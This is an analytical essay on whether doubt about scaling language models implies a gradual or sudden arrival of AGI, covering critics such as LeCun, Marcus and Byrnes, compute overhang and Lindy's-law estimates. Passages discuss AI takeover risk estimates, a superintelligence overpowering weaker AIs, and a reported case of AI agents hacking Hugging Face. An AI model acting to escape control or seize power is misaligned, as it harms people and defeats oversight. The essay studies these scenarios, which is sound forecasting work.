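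This supports the gradualists, but less than it seems to, because a jump far smaller than a hundred years can still be alarming. AlexNet and the transformer each took over their field, though neither reached even the ten-year mark. Ten years is a long time in AI, and as of December 2026 the transformer is less than ten years old. A method that put AI five years ahead of its trend overnight would seem enormous to anyone living through it, even though it would look minor in this collection.

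A smooth trend can also be fast enough to count as a sudden jump, defined here as one that happens within two years. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow a hundredfold in two years while staying on trend. The rapid rise of the ARC-AGI-3 scores also shows that AI can change a lot within two years.

Some differences between AGI and the past cases suggest a more gradual arrival, and others a more sudden one. Grace found that jumps were most common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship. These had 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. AGI is about overall ability, which depends on many features, so if this pattern holds, it should arrive more gradually than increases in ship size did.

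However, a jump often marked the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at least once, and in fourteen of them a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace warns that this observation was quick and needs checking. If the pattern holds for AI, the first surprising result from a new method would be a reason to expect more soon, rather than a one-time gain that people could take their time adjusting to.

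The largest difference is that earlier inventions could not help invent their successors. Faster ships could not help design the airplane, nor could AlexNet help design the transformer. The matrix result of 2026 is an early exception, since an AI found the new method after people had spent 36 years improving the old one by less than 0.005. Past trends mostly reflect how fast human researchers worked, so they are a poor guide to a period in which AI does much of the research.

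## Allies, opponents and audiences: social reasons the two doubts go together

Neither the critics' arguments nor the historical record rules out doubting scaling while expecting a sudden jump to AGI, but few well-known skeptics hold both views. Part of the reason may be social. Critics of scaling argue against people who also predict a fast takeoff, they speak to audiences who want a simple answer, and they stop being called skeptics if they sound too worried.

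The evidence for these explanations varies in strength. Labels clearly hide some skeptics who expect a jump, though nobody knows how many. There is suggestive evidence that a shared opponent links the two doubts, but only weak evidence that money does.

### One opponent for both doubts

The heads of AI companies and the people who warn about AI disagree on a lot, but many on both sides forecast very powerful AI within a few years. Williams describes a set of views common among people who work on AI and its safety, rationalists (an online community devoted to clear reasoning) and effective altruists (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources). In this set of views, recursive self-improvement will begin within a few years and quickly produce superintelligence, which will transform the world very shortly afterwards.

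A scaling skeptic can reject all of this by saying that language models can't do the research. This argument rules out only an early start, but few people in the public debate argue that AGI will arrive late but suddenly, so skeptics seldom have to address that possibility.

LeCun has expressed both doubts together for years. Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023) also reported his prediction that language models were a passing fad. Later, someone on Threads asked him whether Anthropic's Dario Amodei was an "AI Doomer," an "AI Hyper" or both. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* quotes his answer: "He is a doomer, but he keeps working on 'AGI'." LeCun concluded that Amodei was dishonest or corrupt, or had a "huge superiority complex."

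He was just as harsh in his October 2026 interview with Forlini. He called effective altruism "super toxic," said its followers in AI labs suffer from "paranoia," and called Amodei "deluded" and "crazy." As evidence of Amodei's ties to the movement, he pointed out that Amodei's sister Daniela, the president of Anthropic, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two charities aligned with it. Amodei denies being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says its employees hold a range of views.

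Even if LeCun is right about all these people, that isn't evidence of how fast a machine with a good world model would improve. The interview shows that he associates forecasts of sudden, dangerous AI with people he distrusts. But he may distrust them because he thinks their forecasts are wrong, so the interview can't show that distrust shaped his own forecast. A quarrel with language-model companies can't explain Chollet's view, since he argued against an intelligence explosion before OpenAI released its first GPT model.

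People can also dismiss warnings about AI without doubting scaling. Hong (2026), in *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons*, reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that scaling depends on, put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and suspected the motives of AI leaders who warn of one. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI now combine very short timelines to AGI with a very slow takeoff. If so, expecting gradual change may be linked more to a lack of worry than to doubt about language models. But this is a suspicion rather than a survey result, and Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by what AI does in the outside world, so many of these people may expect gradual effects and have no firm view on how quickly capabilities will grow.

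### Is talk of doom a form of marketing?

In one argument, the companies and the people who warn about them are a single opponent. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's hype and turns it into a warning. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes his related 2024 complaint that critical researchers keep studying the latest hyped technology, which few people use yet, and neglect technologies that already do harm.

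Applied to AI, the argument is that a warning that a product could end the world also advertises its power. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls such warnings from AI leaders "doom trolling" in Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026). In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) claims that a decade of talk about doom has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors "toss in billions more" each time.

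LeCun disagrees that warnings of doom help sell AI. He told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine." But Capacity's *Don’t listen to CEOs* (2026) quotes him as saying, in response to Amodei's forecasts of office job losses, that chief executives have a "vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. These views are consistent, because a company that says its AI can replace office workers is more or less describing what it sells, unlike one that says its AI might kill its customers.

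People who have worked at AI companies also say the fear is real. Marcus quotes Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that this "is not a marketing stunt" and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, agreed. He made two claims that would be odd in an advertisement: that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is over 10%, and that the company doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

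Marcus accepts that many of these people are sincere. His claim about money could still be true, because investors can respond to a sincere warning as easily as to a cynical one. But he doesn't compare investment after warnings with investment at other times, and investors had many other reasons to invest, including fast-growing revenue.

Even if warnings bring in money, that is no reason to dismiss Byrnes. A company that sells language models gains nothing when he says that they will never reach superintelligence and that something trained on a gaming card will. People who have come to see predictions of sudden AGI as sales pitches may ignore his argument anyway.

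### A message that is hard to get across

It is awkward to say on television that scaling language models won't produce AGI but that a later method might produce it suddenly. If an interviewer asks whether people should worry, a skeptic with this view has to answer no for now and maybe later, then explain why AGI could arrive without much warning.

The full title of Marcus's essay ends with "by 2030," so he is predicting only that people will survive the next few years. He writes in it that superintelligence doesn't exist yet but presumably will eventually. Someone who saw only the headline might think he was ruling out dangerous AI altogether. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), he separately doubts extinction at any date because people are too resilient and too spread out, a reason that doesn't depend on how fast AI improves.

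A critic who wants to calm people has a motive to avoid discussing a sudden jump to AGI. LeCun says that warnings from AI executives have terrified the public. He would hardly calm anyone by adding that his own approach might go from the level of a dog to far beyond people within a year. This motive explains why someone might say less about a sudden jump, but there is no sign that LeCun privately considers one likely.

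LeCun also has a financial interest. In June 2026 he warned that AI labs faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised prices, and Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, pointed out that he was "also selling the alternative." AMI Labs clearly benefits if investors believe language models will fail, but it is less clear that it benefits if they expect the alternative to improve gradually. A long timetable gives the company more time before it looks late, and gradual progress is less likely to attract regulators. But investors might well pay more for a method that could overtake all its competitors in a year.

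The timing also suggests that money was not the original cause. LeCun called a hard takeoff "utterly impossible" in April 2023, almost three years before AMI Labs announced its funding. He was working for Meta, which was building its own language models, so calling them a fad can't have helped his employer. Money may make it harder for him to change his mind now, though.

### People who fear a jump lose the label "skeptic"

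Byrnes is as sure as LeCun that language models won't reach superintelligence. But he writes for people who work on AI safety and calls himself a "foom & doomer," so people think of him as a safety researcher. Among four critics who all doubt scaling, the label seems to depend on fear of catastrophe more than on expected speed:

| Critic | Expects a sudden step to AGI? | Fears an AI catastrophe? | Usual label |
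|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | No | No | Skeptic |
| Marcus | Has said little | Fears serious harm, but not extinction | Skeptic |
| Deutsch | Yes, but no explosion afterwards | Mainly if people enslave AGIs | Skeptic |
| Byrnes | Yes | Yes | Safety researcher |

Deutsch can expect AGI to arrive in one step and still be accepted by other skeptics, because he doesn't think it would surpass humans.

This sorting can make gradualism look much more common among skeptics than it is. Suppose 100 people doubt scaling, of whom 60 expect AGI to arrive gradually and 40 suddenly. If people classify 10% of the first group and 80% of the second under "safety," 54 gradualists and 8 others are still seen as skeptics. Gradualists then make up 87% of the visible skeptics, compared with 60% of all skeptics.

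Those numbers are invented, and nobody has counted the real ones. If Byrnes is right in guessing that over 95% of the safety field believes in scaling, a field of 1,000 people would include fewer than 50 skeptics, some of whom might expect gradual progress by another route. That is too few to change the results of a survey of thousands of AI researchers, but a lot compared with the handful of famous critics.

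### Alliances against language models

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes another way doubt about language models can draw attention away from what comes after them. Campaigns to delay AGI mostly attack language models. He worries that researchers looking for a more powerful method can use this focus to win support, and imagines one telling campaigners, "I don't like LLMs either! Clearly we are on the same team!"

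He says this is already happening. He considers research on a successor to language models the most dangerous kind, and says almost everyone he can think of who does it describes it in words that suggest safety, such as "controllability," "robustness" and "interpretability." He thinks they are generally sincere and have fooled themselves first. He expects them to convince friends, colleagues and regulators too.

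An alliance of this kind would work best if nobody asked how fast the new method might improve, because a campaigner who wants to pause AI would be unlikely to support a laboratory whose method might go from a toy to superintelligence in a year. So both sides have a reason to talk about the faults of language models and to avoid discussing how quickly a successor might advance.

Byrnes describes an alliance that could form and is worth watching for, but the evidence that it has formed is thin. He gives a few examples of researchers using such language but doesn't show that campaigners have started to support them. His judgment that these researchers' work is the most dangerous also assumes that he is right about the next method. And LeCun, the best-known person building an alternative, isn't seeking the campaigners' support, since he calls the movement many of them come from a "complete disaster."

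### Marcus wants strict regulation

Doubting scaling doesn't always go with a call for calm, as Marcus shows. In late August 2026, he spoke with Brangham and Norris about OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face (*Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*). He wanted binding best practices that change over time, as in finance, and criminal liability for companies that ignore them and cause harm. In September he called for a public boycott of generative AI. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026), he also attacked people who support liability as a substitute for regulation, because he wants both.

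In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a bill in Congress that would permanently ban research into superhuman AI. He thinks the United States may need a pause, perhaps of several years, and certainly needs an AI agency, which he recommended to the Senate in 2023. But he calls a permanent ban by one country too broad and says the bill focuses too much on hypothetical dangers.

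As an alternative, he praises wording by Anthony Aguirre, under which developers could build systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing an independent authority that they can control them. This wording doesn't mention language models and would apply equally to the cheap hybrid method Marcus hopes someone will invent. It would therefore suit someone who doubts scaling and has no idea how suddenly its successor will arrive.

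Marcus is only a partial counterexample, because most of the rules he wants address harms that AI can already cause. He shows that a scaling skeptic can treat AI as an urgent problem, but not that such a skeptic is likely to expect AGI to arrive suddenly.

### Christiano expected a gradual takeoff and is alarmed anyway

Paul Christiano is an exception because he doubts sudden takeoff without being a skeptic of scaling. For years he was the leading defender of gradual takeoff against Eliezer Yudkowsky. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says he held the "gradualist torch" but still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

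In November 2026 Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." He meant a world in which AI systems make the decisions and people can't stop them. Wells reports in *Driverless* (2026) that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano hopes governments will slow development, but thinks the risk would be exceptionally high even then.

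A few days later he gave shorter-term odds in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026). He put the risk of AI takeover within a year at closer to 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at maybe one in three if nobody slows down. His reasons included hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

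Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes his statement from that time, which says the industry, "including OpenAI," isn't on track to make the risk acceptable. He now wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks will take at least months. Otherwise, if a company slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its methods and race ahead. This view doesn't serve an AI company's commercial interests, and he says that few people share it and that he speaks as a private citizen.

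His warning doesn't have to contradict his old position. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still a terrible place to ski. AI could reach superintelligence in 2027 through modest improvements every few weeks.

That would still count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's own economic test if world output doubled within a year soon afterwards. But he expected a gradual takeoff for years and didn't find the prospect especially comforting.

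### The same questions for people who expect a sudden takeoff

Social explanations apply just as well to the other side. The views Williams lists are also a package, and many of the people who hold them know one another, read the same blogs and have worked for the same few organizations. Someone who joins this group because of one claim will hear the others constantly.

People who forecast sudden AGI also have financial interests. A forecast of sudden catastrophe is a stronger fundraising appeal than a forecast of slow change that society can correct along the way. Marcus estimates that people who warn of doom have raised close to a billion dollars, perhaps more, and calls them "fabulous at getting publicity." AI company employees often own shares, which a forecast of imminent superintelligence can make more valuable. Career choice also selects for belief in sudden change, because a person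 who expects decades of gradual change has less reason to work on preventing a sudden disaster.

LeCun adds that fear has impaired their judgment. Forlini cites a Financial Times report that staff at several leading AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute had sought counseling or taken time off because of distress about their work. But people with good evidence of an approaching disaster would be distressed too, so it's unclear from the report whether the distress caused the forecasts or resulted from them.

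Social pressure in the safety field doesn't always favor belief in a sudden jump either. Byrnes says that most of his colleagues consider his kind of scenario extremely unlikely or already disproved, and sums up their attitude as "lol, can you believe that some people used to believe that?" Many of them believe that language models will rapidly improve themselves, but the idea of an obscure new method overtaking everything else is unfashionable among them too. Byrnes's view is therefore hard to explain as an attempt to fit in, though disagreeing with his colleagues doesn't make him right.

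### What a social cause does to the evidence

A belief can have a social cause and still be true. Most people believe the Earth goes around the Sun because a teacher told them, and would have believed the opposite if they had gone to school in 1300. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a belief because of where it came from.

Social causes do change how much we can learn from the fact that many people agree. Suppose a critic who thinks independently is twice as likely to predict gradual AGI if AGI really will be gradual. Someone who starts with even odds then hears eight critics predict it:

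| How the eight critics formed their views | Odds after hearing them | Chance that AGI will be gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Each thought independently | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |
| Seven copied the eighth | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| All would have said it whatever the truth | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Even in the last row, the chance only returns to its starting value. If LeCun predicted gradual progress purely to oppose Amodei, his prediction wouldn't be evidence for either gradual progress or a sudden jump.

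Using the table also means judging the critics by their credibility, which makes sense only for someone who can't judge their arguments. An author's motive doesn't make an argument worse. If human-level AI needs several inventions that will arrive years apart, LeCun has a good reason to expect gradual progress, regardless of his opinion of effective altruists or how much money his company has raised.

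## When doubt about scaling supports a gradual arrival, and when it does not

If Marcus is right that AI needs a paradigm shift, and language models never become AGI, then how suddenly AGI arrives depends on the method that replaces them, especially on whether its early versions are useful and how much computing power is already available for it. A person can doubt scaling without knowing either. That doubt makes a sudden arrival through language models less likely but one through a new method more likely, so it can shift a forecast in either direction.

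### The critics' reasons, side by side

If someone published a cheap new method next year that learned most jobs from a handful of examples and ran on computers companies already own, only some of the critics' reasons for expecting gradual progress would still hold. This gives one way to compare the critics.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks's reasons for expecting gradual change have little to do with language models. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Even software then takes 20 years or more to spread widely. Linux, for example, dates from 1991, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. Brooks also estimates that a technology has to be in large-scale use for over 50 years before it reshapes the world economy.

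| Critic | What is missing | Why progress would be gradual | Would this survive a cheap new method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | A world model, memory, planning at several levels | AGI needs several separate inventions | Only if the method left some of them missing |
| Marcus | Symbols combined with networks | He says little about speed, but thinks integration is slow | Mostly not, since he hopes for such a method |
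| Chollet | Efficient learning of new skills | Research gets harder, and each bottleneck gives way to another | Partly, though data would matter much less |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Reliability, among other things | Organizations change slowly | Yes in hospitals and courts, much less inside AI companies |
| Brooks | Nothing specific, since he argues about technology in general | Deployment takes decades | Yes |
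| Patel in 2025 | Continual learning | Companies release crude versions and copy each other | Only if the first version was crude |
| Karpathy | Several abilities, including continual learning | Reliability takes years, and growth absorbs new inventions | The point about growth would |
| Deutsch | The ability to create explanations | He expects a single step, but no explosion | Does not apply |
| Byrnes | A simple core of intelligence | He expects a jump | Does not apply |

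The reasons for expecting a gradual arrival that hold up best concern the world outside the laboratory, and they don't depend on language models failing. LeCun's list of missing inventions does depend on that, and a new method that needs little compute would undermine his list more than almost anything else in the table. Doubt about scaling therefore supports gradualism only as long as nobody finds such a method.

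According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a longer, smoother path partly because they think today's capabilities will turn out to be overblown. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on bar exams, but the exam tests few of the skills lawyers use at work. An AI that learned law by practicing it would remove this reason but not their reasons involving courts and firms.

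Brooks's time scales also allow for fast progress in the laboratory. He describes a "gold rush phase" after an idea works, when major tweaks come along every six months or so. Researchers published the first computational models of neurons in 1943, and neural networks took over image labeling in 2012. A method can evidently have little influence for decades and then transform its field within a year or two. The decades of slow deployment that Brooks describes only start after that.

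### One route to a jump closes and another opens

In AI 2027 and similar forecasts, progress speeds up because language models take over AI research. Someone who thinks language models can't do that research has a good reason not to expect this self-improvement route to produce an intelligence explosion in the next few years. But that person also thinks AGI requires an idea nobody has found yet, and the other things it requires may keep growing in the meantime. AGI could then arrive suddenly once the idea is found, which is the missing-idea route.

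Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman described the missing-idea route in a 2010 talk. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) compares two possible bottlenecks. If hardware holds AI back, the first human-level AI will use about as much computing power as its developers can afford, leaving little for extra copies, and the supply of chips will at first limit the speed of an intelligence explosion. If software holds AI back, chips will keep improving while researchers look for the missing insights. Once researchers find those insights, they can immediately run many copies of the AI, or very fast ones. Sandberg concludes that it is "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity."

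LeCun and Karpathy more or less expect AGI to arrive late but gradually. Their position is coherent because Sandberg's argument for a sudden leap requires the last insight to make a large difference by itself. If AI improves through hundreds of small inventions, and companies immediately apply each one on their best computers, no overhang of unused computing power builds up. An overhang makes a leap bigger, but something else has to cause the leap. The disagreement is therefore about how much each remaining invention will improve AI, and a late arrival doesn't settle that.

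The routes also differ in how much warning people would have. Thousands of people are watching for signs that language models can do AI research, so an explosion that began with those models would be fast but would come with some warning. If someone instead found a missing idea in a field that hardly anyone was following, the jump could come with almost none.

A little arithmetic shows how the doubt can work in both directions. Let *s* be the chance that scaling reaches AGI, *p* the chance of a sudden arrival if it does, and *q* the chance of a sudden arrival if it doesn't:

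chance of a sudden arrival = *s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *q*

The table uses invented numbers for three people. It compares each person's result when they are 80% sure of scaling with their result when they are 20% sure.

| Person | *p* | *q* | Result at *s* = 80% | Result at *s* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worries most about self-improvement | 50% | 20% | 44% | 26% |
| Sees no difference | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
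| Worries most about a missing idea | 20% | 50% | 26% | 44% |

Doubt about scaling should make a sudden arrival of AGI seem less likely to someone who worries about self-improvement, and more likely to someone who worries about a missing idea. It supports a gradual arrival only if a sudden one is more likely when scaling works (probability *p*) than when it fails (probability *q*), and a chart of language-model progress provides very little evidence about *q*. Someone who thinks both probabilities are low can consistently doubt scaling and expect a gradual arrival. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* takes roughly this position. It finds no argument that should raise the chance of a large jump above the very low base rate for technology in general, though it calls the question open.

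The self-improvement route may also still be open, because a language model might be able to do most AI research without being able to run a company or edit a podcast, as Patel now expects. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. But in a November test described in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real tasks from its own work.

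If language models fall short of AGI but are good enough to find the missing idea, scaling could still lead to AGI indirectly. A skeptic should then expect *q* to be higher than if only people were looking, because the same models could start improving the new method as soon as it worked. To avoid this conclusion, a skeptic would have to doubt that language models can help much in building AGI, which is a stronger position than doubting that scaled-up models will *be* AGI.

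### Five missing parts

"Many parts are missing" sounds like a guarantee of gradual progress. Whether it is one depends on how the parts combine. Suppose AGI needs five inventions, and researchers make one every three years from 2028 to 2040. Here is how capable the best system would be, as a percentage of AGI, under three simple rules:

| Year | Inventions made | Each adds a fifth | Each missing one halves ability | The weakest part sets ability |
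|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1 | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| 2031 | 2 | 40% | 13% | 0% |
| 2034 | 3 | 60% | 25% | 0% |
| 2037 | 4 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 2040 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The inventions and their dates are the same in every column. If each invention adds a fifth of the ability, people have twelve years to get used to steadily better AI. If the weakest part limits the whole system, nothing visible happens until 2040, and then AGI arrives all at once. A critic who counted five missing parts in 2027 and said AGI was over a decade away would have been right on both points, but could still have been badly wrong about how much warning people would get.

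The halving rule may be the most realistic of the three, since most abilities are more useful in combination. A good memory, for example, is more useful to a system that can also plan. Under this rule, progress looks slow for most of the period, and half of the total ability arrives with the last invention.

Even if a system is only as good as its weakest part, its ability may not jump, because the last part may improve slowly. If researchers already have four excellent parts and the fifth goes from useless to excellent over ten years, the whole system improves over that decade. Patel expected continual learning to improve this gradually. The system's ability jumps only if the last part goes from useless to good within a year or two.

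Makeshift substitutes also make the step smaller. Suppose substitutes such as written notes in place of lasting memory bring every missing part up to 40% of its full level. The weakest-part rule then gives 40% from the start and 100% in 2040. That is still a big step, but it starts from a system that people already use and have begun to regulate.

The commercial success of language models is good evidence that an AI with several parts missing can be worth a lot of money. It is weaker evidence that the same is true of their successor, which may lack the head start that language models got from copying people. LeCun's list supports a gradual arrival to the extent that people would buy a machine with only two or three of the listed parts, and he hasn't shown that they would.

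### How long a missing idea might take to find

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) disputes the inference that AGI is too far off to worry about if it needs a new paradigm. He lists landmarks on the way to today's language models, including the multi-layer perceptron (an early neural network) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024. He asks how far back the path to AGI splits from the path to language models. AGI may need a change as big as the transformer, which came nine years before the essay, or one as big as deep learning, which came sixteen years before it.

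Alexander uses these ages to estimate the wait with a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law, by which a process nobody understands will probably go on for about as long as it already has. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, from the same month, explains the rule with geysers. If a sign says that a geyser last erupted 10 minutes ago, an eruption within the hour seems likely, but if the sign says 100,000 years ago, it would be an amazing coincidence.

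In its exact form, the rule says that after *a* years without an event, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is:

*a* ÷ (*a* + *t*)

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows one way to derive it. Suppose new paradigms arrive at a steady rate of *k* per year, but nobody knows *k*. For any particular *k*, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*kT*). Now treat every value of *k* from zero up to some maximum *K* as equally likely. Averaged over all those values, the chance of seeing none in *T* years comes to about 1 ÷ (*KT*), once *T* is fairly long. For someone who has already waited *a* years, the chance of waiting at least *t* more is the average for *a* + *t* years divided by the average for *a* years:

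[1 ÷ *K*(*a* + *t*)] ÷ [1 ÷ *Ka*] = *a* ÷ (*a* + *t*)

The unknown maximum cancels out. The true rate never changes in this model, so a long wait is evidence that the rate was low all along.

With *a* = 9, the chance of another change as big as the transformer works out as follows:

| Within | Chance |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% |
| 3 years | 25% |
| 9 years | 50% |
| 27 years | 75% |
| 81 years | 90% |

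The median wait for a change as big as deep learning is sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it takes only about five. Alexander points out that people who believe in language models expect AGI in about three to five years. So needing a new paradigm doesn't rule out AGI arriving soon.

The formula looks more precise than it is. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, finds flaws in two other common derivations. He thinks people should use the formula only for things with no identifiable time scale. It gives an 80-year-old an even chance of reaching 160, which we can reject because we know how long people live. Caves's own example is the Chicago White Sox baseball team, which by 1996 hadn't won the World Series since 1917. The formula gave the team a 10% chance of winning one by 2005. Treating it as one of about thirty equally good teams gave 26%, and it won in 2005.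 One win is weak evidence, but the second calculation is better because it takes into account how many teams compete.

If Brooks is right that ideas in AI research need 10 to 20 years before a solid demonstration, a paradigm that arrives by 2029 must already exist in some half-working form. This is plausible, since few people in 2018 knew how important the transformer would be. The next change of that size may already have happened without anyone recognizing it.

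The rule would also have done badly on Alexander's own list. In 2009, after 42 years without a landmark, it would have implied about a 2% chance that modern deep learning would arrive within a year. The result depends heavily on the starting landmark. If the count starts from the reasoning models of 2024, the median wait for the next such advance is only two years.

Alexander's figures cover only a single discovery, and this limit matters more for LeCun's argument. If discoveries keep coming at the same unknown steady rate, the chance of at least *n* of them within *t* years is [*t* ÷ (*a* + *t*)]^*n*. Five changes as big as the transformer would have only about a 3% chance of all arriving within nine years, and the median wait would be about 60 years. Someone who believes that AGI needs five such changes can reasonably call it far off. Deutsch and Byrnes can't use this argument, because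 they think one idea may be enough.

Alexander expects discoveries to come faster than the rule predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and AI will soon add to their number. Sandberg doubted that more researchers would help much with insights of this kind. He thought 10,000 people working for a year probably couldn't beat 1,000 people working for ten years, since researchers often have to finish one experiment before they can design the next.

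The date of the discovery doesn't determine what happens afterwards, which Alexander expects to be fairly gradual. He thinks AI companies won't risk a new paradigm while adding computing power to language models still produces results. When that stops, he expects them to spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have, after which progress will resume from the same level at about the same pace. He describes a similar pattern in airspeed records, where propellers improved until they reached their limits and jet engines took over.

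This would be a gradual transition, and it is probably the best explanation of why a missing idea needn't cause a jump. But it works only if the companies adopt the new method while it is about as good as the old one. If they neglect it for years because language models are doing well, it may improve a lot unnoticed before someone tries it in a huge data center, which could make the transition abrupt as well as late.

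### The computing power that builds up during the wait

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Total capacity, including older chips, grew by a similar factor in a year. If growth continues at 2.5-fold, a wait of *t* years multiplies the supply by 2.5^*t*:

| Wait | Computing power compared with today |
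|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 times |
| 3 years | 16 times |
| 5 years | 98 times |
| 9 years | About 3,800 times |

Suppose a new method would need all of a company's computers to run one human-level AI today. If researchers instead found the method in five years, and the company's computing power had grown in step with the industry's, it could run 98 of them on the first day. A training run that would now take 98 days would take one. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes the alternative, in which the software comes before cheap hardware, so powerful AI is expensive and rare at first.

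Growth in computing power will probably slow before it reaches the table's last row. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year between planning a project and using it. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but a new chip factory takes four or five years. At its growth rate at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster by around 2030, and longer lead times would delay this to around 2035. If growth took twice as long, computing power would increase about 10-fold in five years instead of 98-fold. The leading labs showed little sign of slowing by November 2026, when Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the industry's capital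 spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, which can't triple many more times.

Skeptics who expect the AI boom to end in a crash can also reply that the crash would stop the overhang from growing. Companies buy these chips because language models make money, or because investors think they will, so if the models disappoint, the buying stops. The chips already in data centers would still be there, and cheaper to rent, but they wear out and go out of date. The overhang would be largest if language models kept getting more useful and more profitable for a decade without ever becoming AGI.

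A new method may not suit the chips either. Today's AI chips are built to do huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* measures their capacity in operations on 8-bit numbers because language models now mostly use that format. A system that searches through possible programs, like the one Chollet's company wants to build, might spend much of its time on branching decisions, which these chips handle poorly. If it could use only a tenth of their capacity, the 98-fold gain would shrink to about 10-fold. If it could use only a hundredth, it would have no more usable computing power after a five-year wait than a well-suited method would have today. LeCun's world models, however, are neural networks, so they should run well on existing chips.

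There is also little precedent for an overhang causing a leap. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, an AI Impacts study, concludes that overhang is uncommon. It happened to some extent with land speed records, but the faster progress didn't last, and few people put much effort into breaking those records. The lack of cases makes a leap in AI somewhat less likely, but few earlier technologies had billions of dollars' worth of general-purpose equipment ready for whoever found a better way to use it.

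The overhang matters most if AGI needs a moderate amount of computing power. If Byrnes is right that AGI can run on a gaming card, the world has had enough hardware for years, and five more years of growth would change only the number of copies. If the first AGI needs more computing power than anyone will own in 2031, there will be no overhang, and its developers will have to improve it with little computing power to spare.

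### Would the world be any readier?

Time also lets people prepare. During a five-year wait, weaker AI would spread through more firms, courts would decide who is liable for its mistakes, and companies would fix the security holes it found. AGI would then arrive in a world that already had rules and habits for dealing with AI. This is a reason to expect gradual effects rather than gradual gains in capability, but the effects are what matter to most people.

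Sandberg expected the opposite. He thought most societies would be unprepared for a breakthrough that came after a long period of disappointing results, because people have little incentive to maintain defenses against something that seems unlikely. Who is right depends on how much language models improve in the meantime. Sandberg was imagining a field with little visible progress, unlike AI in 2026. If language models keep improving, people will keep preparing for powerful AI, though they may prepare for the wrong kind. For example, rules that apply only to the largest data centers would not cover a method that didn't need one.

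*Foom & Doom 1* considers a more specific version of the hopeful view. Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AI systems could use up the world's "free energy," the unexploited opportunities that a hostile AI might use to gain power, such as badly secured chips and people who are easy to manipulate. Byrnes thinks this would fail. Even if mediocre AGIs had been spreading around the world for five years, he says, a superintelligence could still outbid or crush them all, because it would see opportunities they had missed. He doesn't think having three or five steps on the way to superintelligence would help, since at least one step would be big enough to overwhelm everything before it.

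Byrnes is right that preparation against a weak AI may be useless against a far stronger one. But he assumes large jumps between systems, which is the point in dispute. If each new system is only a little better than those already in use, defenders can adopt it about as fast as attackers can. Some preparations also hold up against any level of intelligence. A program with no security holes is as safe from a brilliant hacker as from a mediocre one, though a hacker could still get in by tricking an employee.

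People could also deliberately slow the last stage. Byrnes allows that a group with a large lead and excellent secrecy could use that lead for careful testing. He thinks this would stretch the transition by months at most, because rivals would need so little computing and research to catch up. If the method were expensive instead, a few companies would control all the necessary data centers, so a slowdown would be easier to organize and check.

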